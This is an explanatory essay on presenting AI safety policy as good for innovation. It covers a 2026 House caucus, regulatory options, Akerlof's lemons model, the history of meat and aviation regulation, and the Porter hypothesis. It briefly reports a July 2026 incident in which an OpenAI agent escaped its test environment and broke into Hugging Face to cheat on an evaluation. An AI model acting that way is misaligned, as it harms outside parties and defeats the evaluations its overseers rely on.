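# Presenting AI safety policy as good for innovation: the arguments, the evidence and the historical cases

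## What "politically viable" and "pro-innovation" mean

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a group of members of the US House of Representatives who want Congress to act on the risks of advanced AI without holding back the American companies that build it. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched it on 19 November 2026. Members use a caucus to learn about a subject and line up votes, though it cannot pass laws. Beyer already co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, whose stated purpose is to inform policymakers. The new group intends to write and endorse bills, and to call in developers and outside experts when something goes wrong with an AI system.

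"We don't have to choose between innovation and safety," Rep. Moran said in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), the launch announcement from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In the same announcement, Whitesides described doing nothing or banning AI altogether as a "false choice". Two months earlier, another bipartisan House group, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), had told President Trump that the country could protect its security, strengthen its technological lead and set rules for AI "at the same time". Supporters of AI safety measures have an understandable reason to talk this way, since governments and companies tend to resist whatever seems likely to slow growth. A proposal that helps growth, or appears to, should therefore meet less resistance. This reasoning combines an economic claim (safety measures help innovation, or do it little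 harm) with a political one (saying so gets the measures adopted), and either could be true without the other.

The slogan also leaves open what Congress should do. The 26 founding members who joined the co-chairs include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-wrote a draft bill that would override state laws on the development of AI models. They also include Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Whitesides and another founding member, the Republican Pat Harrigan, have proposed a much milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, to track how capable AI systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. Whitesides announced it in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. Outside Congress, an advocacy group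 called the American Innovators Network has used "pro-innovation" to describe a pause on state regulation, in a paper titled *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward*.

### The range of safety measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, and usually base it on the computing power used to train the model or on the developer's revenue. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. An incident from July 2026, which the caucus's founders cite, is an example of alignment failing. Without being directed to, an experimental OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

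A safety measure, in the sense that matters here, is a legal duty or public programme meant to reduce harm from AI. Such measures place very unequal burdens on developers. From the lightest to the heaviest, the main ones are:

- Published safety plans. The developer writes down how it will find and limit catastrophic risks, makes the plan public and has to follow it. Most of the cost is staff time.
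- Incident reports. The developer tells regulators when something has gone seriously wrong. This costs little until there is an incident, and then possibly a good deal in reputation.
- Outside audits. An independent organisation checks the developer's work. Under the draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, federally licensed organisations would judge whether each large developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The developer pays fees, opens its systems to outsiders and has to live with a verdict it did not write.
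- Pre-release approval. A public authority can stop a model from reaching the market. Senate negotiators were drafting such a power in September 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- A pause. Developers stop work on the most advanced systems for a time. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose one that would last until a new federal agency has rules and a review process running.

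The pro-innovation case gets harder to make with each step down this list. A company that has to publish a plan can still release the same product on the same day. Audits may delay the release. If models need approval, they can also be refused, and the developer then loses a product. A pause halts the activity its supporters would like to say they are helping, so any benefit to innovation has to come later and be large enough to make up for the lost time. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), the objection to Democrats who favour a pause is that it would stunt innovation and weaken the United States against China.

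The number of companies a measure covers matters as well as how much it requires of each. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, imposes its duties on companies that spend heavily on AI research and development. One of its sponsors, the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, defended it by saying that it leaves startups alone (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). A California law requires only a summary of training data, but it applies to model developers of every size, from small open-source projects to frontier companies. Legislators also combine measures that companies may fear with ones they want. The Senate draft, for example, paired the power to block models with a provision overriding state AI laws.

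### Viability, framing and salience

Political viability is the chance that a measure is adopted, survives changes of government and is enforced. A measure can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, a bare majority may pass a law that the next majority repeals, and an agency without staff or will may not enforce a law that remains in force. Trahan's office addressed enforcement when it said that state attorneys general would share enforcement powers under the draft so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, addressed adoption when he backed the FRONTIER Act as "not perfect" but able to pass. Viability is separate from effectiveness, since a non-binding promise is very easy to adopt but may achieve little.

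Framing means choosing which considerations to stress when presenting a policy. A sponsor can argue for the same audit requirement by pointing to the disasters it may prevent (safety-focused messaging) or the customers it may reassure (opportunity-focused messaging). The overview *Framing Theory* draws on the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman to distinguish equivalency frames from emphasis frames. Equivalency frames put logically identical content in different words, as when a surgeon gives an operation's survival rate instead of its death rate. Emphasis frames bring up different considerations, each of which may be relevant. Opportunity-focused messaging about AI safety is an emphasis frame, so the people who use it are making a separate factual claim, which they sometimes overlook. For example, audits might prevent disasters without reassuring customers.

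Sponsors can also win people over by changing the policy, though an observer who sees only the final vote may credit the message. For example, Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, opposed the FRONTIER Act when Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June 2026. The sponsors then took comments for seven weeks, narrowed the bill's preemption (its overriding of state laws on the same subject) and sharpened the auditing and reporting provisions. Public Knowledge endorsed the result, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, had also had concerns about the draft. In another statement on Capitol Releases, Purser cited the narrower preemption and the strong audits as grounds for confidence.

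Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, not which side they take. For AI, the gap between support and salience is wide. Newsweek reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI. Yet Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) observe in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign for the November 2026 midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar's partner on the ban, disagrees and says AI became a major campaign issue all over the country. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the caucus's founders also cite midterm polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue. But voters can consider AI a major issue and still choose a candidate based on prices or health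 care, so the polling does not really contradict Klaassen, Klonick and Smith's account.

Broad but weak support of this kind rarely produces law. Legislative time is short, and by September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A representative who lets them all fail loses few votes if hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on AI. People who follow a subject closely, and who give money and time because of it, have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. Political scientists call them an issue public, a term Philip Converse introduced in 1964. On AI, this group includes the AI companies. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, wrote on X that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and fund the politicians who pass them,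 and that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it". That is one angry member's opinion, but the incentive he describes is real enough. The 91 percent agreement is also weak because "guardrails" could mean any item on the list above, and support would probably shrink once a pollster named one.

### Four audiences

An argument for a safety measure has to reach at least four audiences, with different powers and worries. The public votes and distrusts the industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Lawmakers have to assemble a majority, which in a closely divided Congress usually means members of both parties. Seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans, which Smalley thought notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI.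 In the executive branch, the president can veto a bill, and agencies have to enforce whatever becomes law. Companies lobby lawmakers and have to comply with the laws that pass.

It was not clear in 2026 that industry was the strongest opponent of AI regulation. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for more government oversight and Trump had resisted it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), and employees of several leading AI companies endorsed Sanders's proposed ban. Trump did sign an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, but the White House was skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies, Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). An assurance that a bill will not burden AI companies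 may therefore please the White House but irritate voters who distrust those companies.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation. States including California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which the Future of Privacy Forum compares with the federal draft in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterms (Associated Press, *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep*, 2026) and take control in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished will then lapse and have to be reintroduced. Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*,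 expects more oversight of the industry and possibly more regulation. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think a federal standard has become more likely but do not expect the differences between state laws to disappear. Trump remains president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

### Three claims inside "pro-innovation"

People who call a safety measure pro-innovation may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

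The low-cost claim is that the measure takes little away from innovation. In December 2024, staff at the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said a bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic AI risks would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation". Trahan made the same claim for the FRONTIER Act, which she said would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Researchers could test the claim by checking what share of development budgets companies spend on compliance, whether release dates slip, and whether investment or new firms move away from places that adopt the rule. A better test would compare developers just above a legal threshold with those just below it. Share prices are a poor measure. Technology stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which Klaassen, Klonick and Smith connect with the change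 in Congress, but investors price expected profits, and a rule can reduce a company's profits without reducing what it invents. Even where the low-cost claim holds, it only removes an objection and gives someone who cares only about growth no reason to want the measure.

That reason comes from the growth claim, which is that the measure causes more innovation or adoption than there would otherwise have been. Three days before its remark about cost, the Center for AI Policy had made a much bolder claim, calling safety measures "essential catalysts" for progress. Whitesides went further, describing safe and controllable AI as "the only path" to the technology's full promise. "Only" is hard to defend for the present, because companies have already sold a great deal of AI without a federal safety law. Obernolte's phrase about giving developers "clear rules of the road" points to a different mechanism,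 predictability for investors. Whatever the mechanism, the evidence must show that the measure caused adoption or investment to rise, compared with similar places or industries that lack it. A survey in which people say they would trust regulated AI more is only a first step, since they may not use it more. What a speaker counts as innovation also matters, because a strict approval process might make hospitals more willing to buy AI systems while slowing the arrival of new ones.

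The insurance claim is that the measure prevents a disaster, or a public backlash after one, that would set innovation back by more than the measure does. Beyer came close to making this claim at the caucus's launch when he said that Congress must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Let *C* be the progress lost because of the measure, *L* the progress that would be lost because of a disaster and its aftermath, and *p* and *q* the chances of the disaster without the measure and with it. The claim holds if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*. The history of other industries provides some evidence about *L*, since some of them had serious accidents and faced political consequences. Estimates of *p* and *q* for AI rest largely on judgement, and they vary widely even among people who look at the same facts.

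An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the case for a policy can depend on the probability of disaster. Suppose a disaster would set progress back ten years and has a 5 percent chance of happening. An audit regime that lowers the chance to 3 percent saves 0.2 years of progress on average, so it helps innovation overall if it delays new models by less than about ten weeks. A six-month pause would have to remove the entire 5 percent risk just to break even. If the chance of disaster were 30 percent, the same pause would only need to lower it to 25 percent. For published plans and incident reports, then, it may be enough to argue that they barely slow innovation, which doesn't require agreement about catastrophe. Advocates of a pause can't make that argument, and a pause can't speed up the work it stops, so their case that it helps innovation depends almost entirely on how likely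 they think the disaster is.

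## The argument that safety rules build trust and trust builds markets

Trust is one mechanism that could make the growth claim true. Suppose a hospital would like to use an AI system to read scans but cannot tell a reliable system from a dangerous one, and so buys neither. If a law makes developers demonstrate reliability, the hospital can buy with confidence and a developer gains a customer. The argument has four premises:

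- Buyers hold back because they cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones.
- The rule makes safety visible to them.
- The extra sales are worth more than the cost of complying.
- The harm that the rule prevents is one that buyers themselves care about.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. People may distrust a product and buy it anyway, or a certificate may cover a danger that no customer worries about. The fourth premise is the biggest problem for AI safety policy, because the disasters that frontier AI laws aim to prevent could hurt many people who are not customers.

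### Akerlof's market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can shrink when sellers know the quality of what they are selling and buyers do not. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

In a market with invented numbers, half the products are safe and half are unsafe. A safe product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make. An unsafe one is worth 20 and costs 10. If buyers could tell them apart, every sale of a safe product would create a gain of 30 for buyer and seller to share. Since they can't, a buyer has an even chance of getting a product worth 100 or one worth 20, and will pay at most 60. That doesn't cover the cost of making a safe product, so the makers of safe products leave. Buyers soon realise that only unsafe products are left, and the price falls to 20 or less.

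If an inspector certifies the safe products at a cost of 10 a unit, a safe product costs 80 in total and buyers will pay up to 100 for it. Each sale then creates a gain of 20 that would be lost without certification. Certification is worthwhile in this market as long as it costs less than 30 a unit.

In Akerlof's own version, no cars are sold. The quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer therefore has a quality of *p*/2. Buyers value that car at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price, so nobody buys.

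The result depends on how common the bad products are. If at least five eighths of the products in the first example were safe, buyers would pay 70 or more without any certificate, the safe makers would stay, and certification would only add to the cost. The certificate also doesn't have to come from a government. A maker who can earn up to 20 on a certified product has good reason to hire a private inspector, and Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and restaurant chains, along with the licensing of doctors and barbers, as ways of vouching for quality. Anyone who wants a law therefore has to explain why private remedies are not enough.

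### How approval can create confidence

One possible explanation is that firms run fewer tests than their customers would like, and only a regulator can make them run more. In *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) built a mathematical model of a regulator that can keep products off the market, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

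In the model, nobody knows exactly how good a product is before it goes on sale, though the firm has a better idea than the regulator. The firm can run up to two tests, which cost money and have public results. Along the way it can apply for approval or give up. The regulator's standard is higher than the firm's own, and high enough that no untested product can pass, so a firm that wants to sell has to test more than it would have chosen to, and some weak products drop out. This leaves buyers less uncertain about what they are getting.

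People try products one at a time and learn from experience. They lose something by giving up a product, so they hesitate to leave one they know for one they know little about. Test results reduce that hesitation. Carpenter and colleagues prove in a model that users switch sooner to a better product if it has gone through approval, sometimes even when an unregulated alternative looked slightly better at the outset. This happens even though the model's users are not averse to risk. The effect also survives if approval does little to improve the products, because the information from testing is enough to produce it.

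This works only if users learn the test results, which in medicine they often don't, and trust the regulator. Approval gives them no confidence if they think firms have duped the regulator or are colluding with it. Carpenter and colleagues leave sudden dangerous failures and some of the costs of approval out of their model, so they do not present it as a sufficient case for creating an approval regime.

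In the model, firms run the tests because the regulator can refuse approval, and this condition is awkward for AI policy. Requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents give the regulator no such power. Pre-release approval fits the model fully, and audits come close if a bad verdict can stop a release. The model therefore gives most support to measures that companies have strong reasons to resist, and little support to the light measures that are easiest to pass.

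Carpenter and colleagues also cite the economist Marc Law, who found that state food regulation in the United States was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods. This supports the general idea that regulation can raise sales, but it is weaker evidence that requiring approval before sale does so, because those state laws had no such requirement.

### Meat inspection, 1879–1906

American meatpackers lost customers over safety before Congress had passed any inspection law. Their exports grew from $21 million in 1870 to $134 million in 1881, led by three Chicago firms, Armour, Swift and Morris. Between 1879 and 1881 Germany and other continental European countries banned American pork, citing hog cholera and trichinosis, which people catch from undercooked meat. Exports fell to $69 million in 1882 and to $59 million by 1889. Newman (2024), who gives these figures in *Playing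 the Defense*, argues that European farmers and packers wanted protection from competition and that a health ban was easier to justify than a tariff. But Newman also accepts that the Chicago firms, like producers elsewhere, sold infected pork.

The packers did not want inspection at first, because they thought it would look like an admission. In 1884 their lobbyist proposed voluntary inspection of exports, paid for by the packers. Congress instead created the Bureau of Animal Industry, which the packers had opposed, to quarantine diseased animals. By 1889 American butchers and farmers were also accusing the packers of selling bad meat, and the packers began to ask for federal inspection paid for by taxpayers. When the Senate took up an inspection bill in 1890, Armour sent a lobbyist to get inspections moved from the ports to the Chicago plants. The resulting law did not cover fresh carcasses.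 Germany and others objected to this omission, and in March 1891 Congress passed a broader law. It required inspection of exported meat before and after slaughter, and offered inspection for meat sold across state lines.

Several countries then lifted their bans, and exports recovered to $114 million by 1900. According to Newman, the federal seal also let the big packers charge an eighth to a quarter of a cent more for their products. The recovery in exports is good evidence that inspection can reopen a market, though it had to satisfy governments rather than shoppers. Export totals don't show whether European shoppers trusted American pork more than before. American shoppers had some reason to trust it less, because the packers were secretly selling condemned meat to them. Congress made that an offence in 1895.

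In February 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago packinghouses, and meat sales fell. Senator Albert Beveridge proposed compulsory inspection at the packers' expense, with sanitary rules set by the Department of Agriculture. The packers fought the bill, and their allies in the House wrote a version that put the cost back on the taxpayer. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a House committee that the packers would accept any number of inspectors, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted the law to cover smaller rivals, who were escaping the losses from condemned animals. Congress passed the House version in June, and Armour promised to support the new law more heartily than anyone.

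Historians disagree about what the packers wanted. Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that they had lobbied for both laws to create a cartel with the government's help. Others, including John Braeman and James Harvey Young, see the 1906 act as an attempt to protect the public. Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1991) traces the 1891 act partly to local slaughterhouses that were losing trade to cheap refrigerated beef, and to farmers who sold livestock to the Chicago firms. Newman thinks the packers were mostly defending themselves, and turned bills they feared into laws they could profit from.

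The fight over Beveridge's bill fits Newman's account better than Kolko's, since firms that had wanted the law all along probably wouldn't have resisted it so strongly. Newman's argument that both laws harmed the public is less convincing. It holds only if the meat was already safe enough, and Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, treats most of the packers' critics as self-interested.

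Little evidence suggests that the 1906 act enlarged the market. By Newman's figures, the number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and the industry put the added cost at three to five cents a pound, about a quarter of the price. Exports fell from $115 million in 1906 to $68 million in 1914. Newman blames *The Jungle* for this drop. If that is right, eight years of compulsory inspection had failed to win foreign buyers back. Scarce livestock and a growing American population may also have left less meat to export.

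### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

Aviation companies asked for regulation earlier and more openly. In 1922 their trade body, the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, counted 1,200 civilian aircraft in the United States. Established companies operated half of them and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Itinerant pilots flying cheap surplus planes had 122 accidents, which injured 100, according to Time's *Aeronautics Dangerous Gypsies*. The figures come from an interested party and don't account for hours flown, but a tenfold difference is hard to dismiss. Passengers were in a position close to that of Akerlof's buyers, because in many states they could not even ask to see a pilot's licence.

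The National Aeronautic Association, which promoted flying, wanted nationwide licences and safety rules. The Harvard Crimson's *National Aeronautical Association Has Many Objects* (1922) quotes its argument that nobody was keener to reduce accidents than "we who are intimately concerned with aviation as an industry". Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation the only industry that favoured its own regulation. The meatpackers' record makes that doubtful, and Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls the remark hyperbole, probably meant to liven up a congressman's speech. Lee also finds that Hoover prompted the industry to work out solutions through trade associations, which would then cooperate with the government. The industry did want rules, but the government had helped to organise that demand.

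Passing a law still took years. According to Downs in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, aircraft manufacturers distrusted one another, defenders of states' rights objected to federal control, and several bills failed. In September 1925, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow after the Navy lost an airship and General Billy Mitchell publicly attacked the administration's aviation policy. The board heard 99 witnesses and recommended a civil aviation bureau. Coolidge signed the resulting act on 20 May 1926.

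William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer and a governor of the National Aeronautic Association, wrote much of the House bill and became the first federal aviation regulator. *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile by today's regulator, the FAA, also says that people with commercial interests in air transport pushed for safety standards. MacCracken's first regulations, issued on 31 December 1926, required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate commerce.

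Commercial aviation then grew quickly, but safety rules were only one of several causes. Congress had voted in 1925 to pay private companies to carry airmail. Van der Linden (2002) argues in *Airlines and Air Mail* that companies formed to win these contracts, and that the federal government largely created the industry by paying for them. The 1926 act also required the Secretary of Commerce to foster air commerce, an early form of the dual mandate, under which one agency both promotes an industry and regulates its safety. Under the act, the government installed light and radio beacons, which help an airline whether or not passengers trust its pilots. The companies evidently expected licensing to be good for business, but the effect of passengers' confidence on later growth is impossible to separate from the effect of the subsidies.

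### Distrust and the use of AI

More than a billion people use AI, although most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Distrust has therefore not kept people away from AI the way it keeps buyers away in Akerlof's example. This weakens the first premise, at least for ordinary consumers.

One likely reason is that a chatbot is easy to try. Someone who asks for a recipe or a draft letter can judge the answer at once, whereas Akerlof's buyers have to pay before they can judge what they bought. Also, the poll question was about executives, and people can distrust the head of a company and still find its product useful.

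However, a high count of users doesn't rule out widespread caution. It includes people who ask AI for recipes but would never ask it about a tumour, and it leaves out purchases that wary businesses decided against. The trust argument is most plausible for buyers such as hospitals and banks, which can't discover in a week's trial that a system fails badly in one case out of ten thousand, and which will get much of the blame when it does. Even without a safety law, though, these buyers can demand warranties, run longer trials or commission a private audit. They may also be holding back because of price or old computer systems, which a safety law would not change.

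Researchers could test this argument by comparing sales of similar AI products under different rules. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses the differences between American and European testing requirements for medical devices to estimate their effect on the market. State AI laws are less useful for this comparison because buyers everywhere can read a safety plan that a developer publishes for California.

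Even if such a study found that testing rules make hospitals buy more AI, it would be weak support for a frontier AI bill, because the two kinds of rule cover different dangers. A hospital wants to know how often a system misreads a scan, while the auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would look at catastrophic risk. Whether a developer passed that audit would not show how accurately its product reads scans.

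### When the harm falls on someone else

The main objection to the trust argument is that catastrophic harm from AI is largely an externality, meaning that it falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Hugging Face, for instance, had not bought the OpenAI agent that broke into it. Better information does not solve the problem, because customers may still want a product they know is dangerous to strangers.

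The certified product in the earlier example costs 80, including certification, and is worth 100 to its buyer. Suppose it is perfectly safe for the buyer, but each unit does an expected 30 of harm to other people, perhaps by making cyberattacks slightly easier. The buyer and seller together gain 20 and everyone else loses 30, so each sale leaves society 10 worse off. Certification makes society worse off in this case, because these products would not have been on the market without it.

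Suppose that a safeguard costing 15 a unit would remove the harm to others. The product then costs 95 and buyers will still pay no more than 100, so the gain to buyer and seller shrinks from 20 to 5. Society goes from losing 10 on each sale to gaining 5. The safeguard is well worth requiring, but it attracts no extra customers, and a company that adopted it voluntarily could lose business to one that didn't. If the safeguard cost 25, the product would cost more than anyone would pay and sales would stop. Society would still be better off, because it would no longer lose 10 on each sale. An advocate would be wrong to promise that either rule would grow the market, even though both would benefit society.

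The meat and aviation laws don't help answer this objection, because they mainly protected customers. *The Jungle* is still suggestive. Sinclair set out to write about the exploitation of packinghouse workers, but the book led to meat inspection.

### Whether a disaster would cut demand

Defenders of the trust argument can reply that a disaster that hurts strangers will also frighten customers, who may turn against the whole industry and not only the company at fault. If so, preventing disasters protects sales. Preventing them may require a rule, because a company with a tenth of the market would pay the full cost of its precautions but keep only a tenth of the sales they saved. Careful companies would then want a law to restrain careless ones, as the established aviation firms did.

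The meat trade offers some support. American exports fell by almost half in a year after European governments banned all American pork, and *The Jungle* reduced sales even though it was a novel. In both cases, however, the reported danger was to the people eating the meat. The export figures also reflect government decisions, which may have had protectionist motives. Early aviation is a counterexample. In 1922 there were 134 accidents, about one for every nine civilian aircraft, yet *Time* called it the greatest year of flying the country had seen. AI has also kept its billion users since the break-in at Hugging Face, but most of them lost nothing by it, so their reaction is a poor guide to what would follow a deadly disaster.

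Even if demand did collapse after a disaster, the industry would have reason to spend no more on preventing one than it expected to lose itself. Suppose that each sale in the example carries an expected 5 of lost future profit for the industry, in addition to the expected 30 of harm to others. Companies acting together would then support a safeguard that cost less than 5 a unit, but they would still oppose the one that costs 15.

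## The argument that safety requirements produce better technology

A safeguard that costs 15 a unit when a law first requires it may cost 5 after engineers have worked on it for a few years, and their work may also improve the product. Companies that oppose the rule because of its initial cost would then lose little from it, or even gain. In this version of the growth claim, customers buy more because the technology is better, not because they trust it more. Economists call this idea the Porter hypothesis and have studied it for over thirty years, almost entirely in environmental regulation.

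### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a professor of business strategy at Harvard, proposed this argument in a short 1991 article. Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, then argued at length that well-designed environmental standards can trigger innovations that offset part of the cost of complying, and sometimes more than all of it. Pollution is often wasted material, so a factory that stops discharging a chemical may also stop paying for it. For example, when Dow Chemical had to close ponds where it evaporated wastewater, it redesigned the process for $250,000 and saved $2.4 million a year.

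The obvious objection is that a company wouldn't need a law to make it save $2.4 million a year, because it would already have done so. Porter and his co-author replied that companies miss many savings because managers have limited attention and incomplete information. They pointed to Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80 percent of the lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before joining. But Green Lights was voluntary, so it also shows that advice can be enough to make companies look for savings they had overlooked.

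Proponents also argue, more surprisingly, that strict rules can end up cheaper than lax ones. A company facing a lax rule only adds a filter at the end of the pipe, whereas a strict rule may force it to redesign the whole process, and the savings come from the redesign. The closest AI equivalent of such a filter is a program that blocks a model's dangerous answers without changing the model.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied in the same journal that Porter's successes were exceptions. American spending on pollution control was $102 billion in 1992, against estimated savings of less than $2 billion, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*. Both sides could be right about their own evidence, because returns to research are very uneven. A few projects can save a lot of money while the average one loses money, and a collection of case studies will tend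 to include the successful few.

Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer made the dispute easier to test in 1997 by separating three versions of the hypothesis:

- Weak: regulation changes what companies invent.
- Narrow: flexible rules, which set a result and leave the method to the company, lead to more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.
- Strong: the innovation more than pays for the cost of the rule, so regulated companies or countries become more competitive.

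The claim that a safety measure is good for growth depends on the strong version of the argument. The weak version could be true because a rule had pulled engineers away from more valuable work.

### Tests of the three versions

The evidence supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis. Jaffe and Palmer found that a 1 percent rise in pollution-control costs was associated with a 0.15 percent rise in research spending, but with no detectable change in the total number of patents. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) lists eight studies that counted only environmental patents, all of which found a positive link with regulation. A rise in environmental patents without a clear rise in total patents is roughly what one would expect if engineers were moving from other work to environmental work. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024)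 pooled 58 papers and also found that regulation increases green innovation.

Evidence on the narrow version is more mixed. Sweden put a charge on nitrogen oxide emissions in 1992 and let plants decide how to cut them. A study of 114 plants found large reductions at little or no cost. When the United States replaced a prescribed technology for sulphur dioxide with tradable allowances, companies found cheaper methods than projected, although complying still cost them money on balance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that flexible rules foster innovation, but found the most consistent effect from command-and-control rules, the least flexible kind. Lah and Kotnik's *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (2025) reviewed 84 highly cited studies and found that researchers usually confirm the weak version, and reject the other two far more often than they reject it.

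The most informative single study of the strong version may be a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries. Paul Lanoie and colleagues examined how the strictness of rules affected innovation, and how both affected business performance. Stricter rules led to more environmental innovation, which improved performance, but the rules also hurt performance directly, and this harm was larger than the gain. The result may change with time, because an earlier study by Lanoie's group of 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec found that stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but raised it enough by the third and fourth to more than make up the loss. Ambec and colleagues point out that most other studies allow no time for innovation to happen.

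Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined over 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely for countries and regions than for companies, which Cohen and Tubb read as consistent with the strong version of the Porter hypothesis. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review, concludes that the benefits of induced innovation do not appear to outweigh the costs of regulation for companies, though the damage to trade, jobs and productivity is small compared with general economic trends.

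This record supports the low-cost claim much better than the growth claim. Environmental rules have usually cost companies less than they feared, but researchers only sometimes find a net gain, so an advocate who promises one may be wrong.

### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year, and 90 percent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lawmakers knew that the technology this required did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association for makers of emission controls. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls the act probably the most famous "technology-forcing" law in American history.

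In 1972 Earnest Starkman, a vice president of General Motors, told Congress that fitting catalytic converters, which use a catalyst to make exhaust gases less harmful, to all 1975 models might lead to a "complete stoppage of the entire production", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and two smaller manufacturers asked for more time. The Environmental Protection Agency refused, but a court ordered it to reconsider, and its *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) gave them another year with weaker interim limits. These limits were tighter in California, which federal law allowed to set its own car standards.

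Production did not stop, and almost all carmakers fitted catalytic converters to their 1975 models. General Motors' new cars used less fuel than the year before, because engineers no longer had to detune engines to keep pollution down. This improved the product, although part of the gain only reversed losses from earlier emission controls. According to a study for the California Air Resources Board, car prices did not seem to reflect the full cost of the equipment, which reduced total sales of new cars only slightly.

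The law was less responsible for the invention itself. Eugene Houdry had invented a catalytic converter in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst. Regulation gave carmakers a reason to develop the device and made unleaded petrol widely available. According to a history excerpted in Live Science, the technology would have come more slowly without California's pressure in the early 1970s. The federal limits also let carmakers choose how to meet them, and Honda met the 1975 standards with a redesigned engine and no converter. If the law had specifically required converters, Honda's engine would not have helped it comply.

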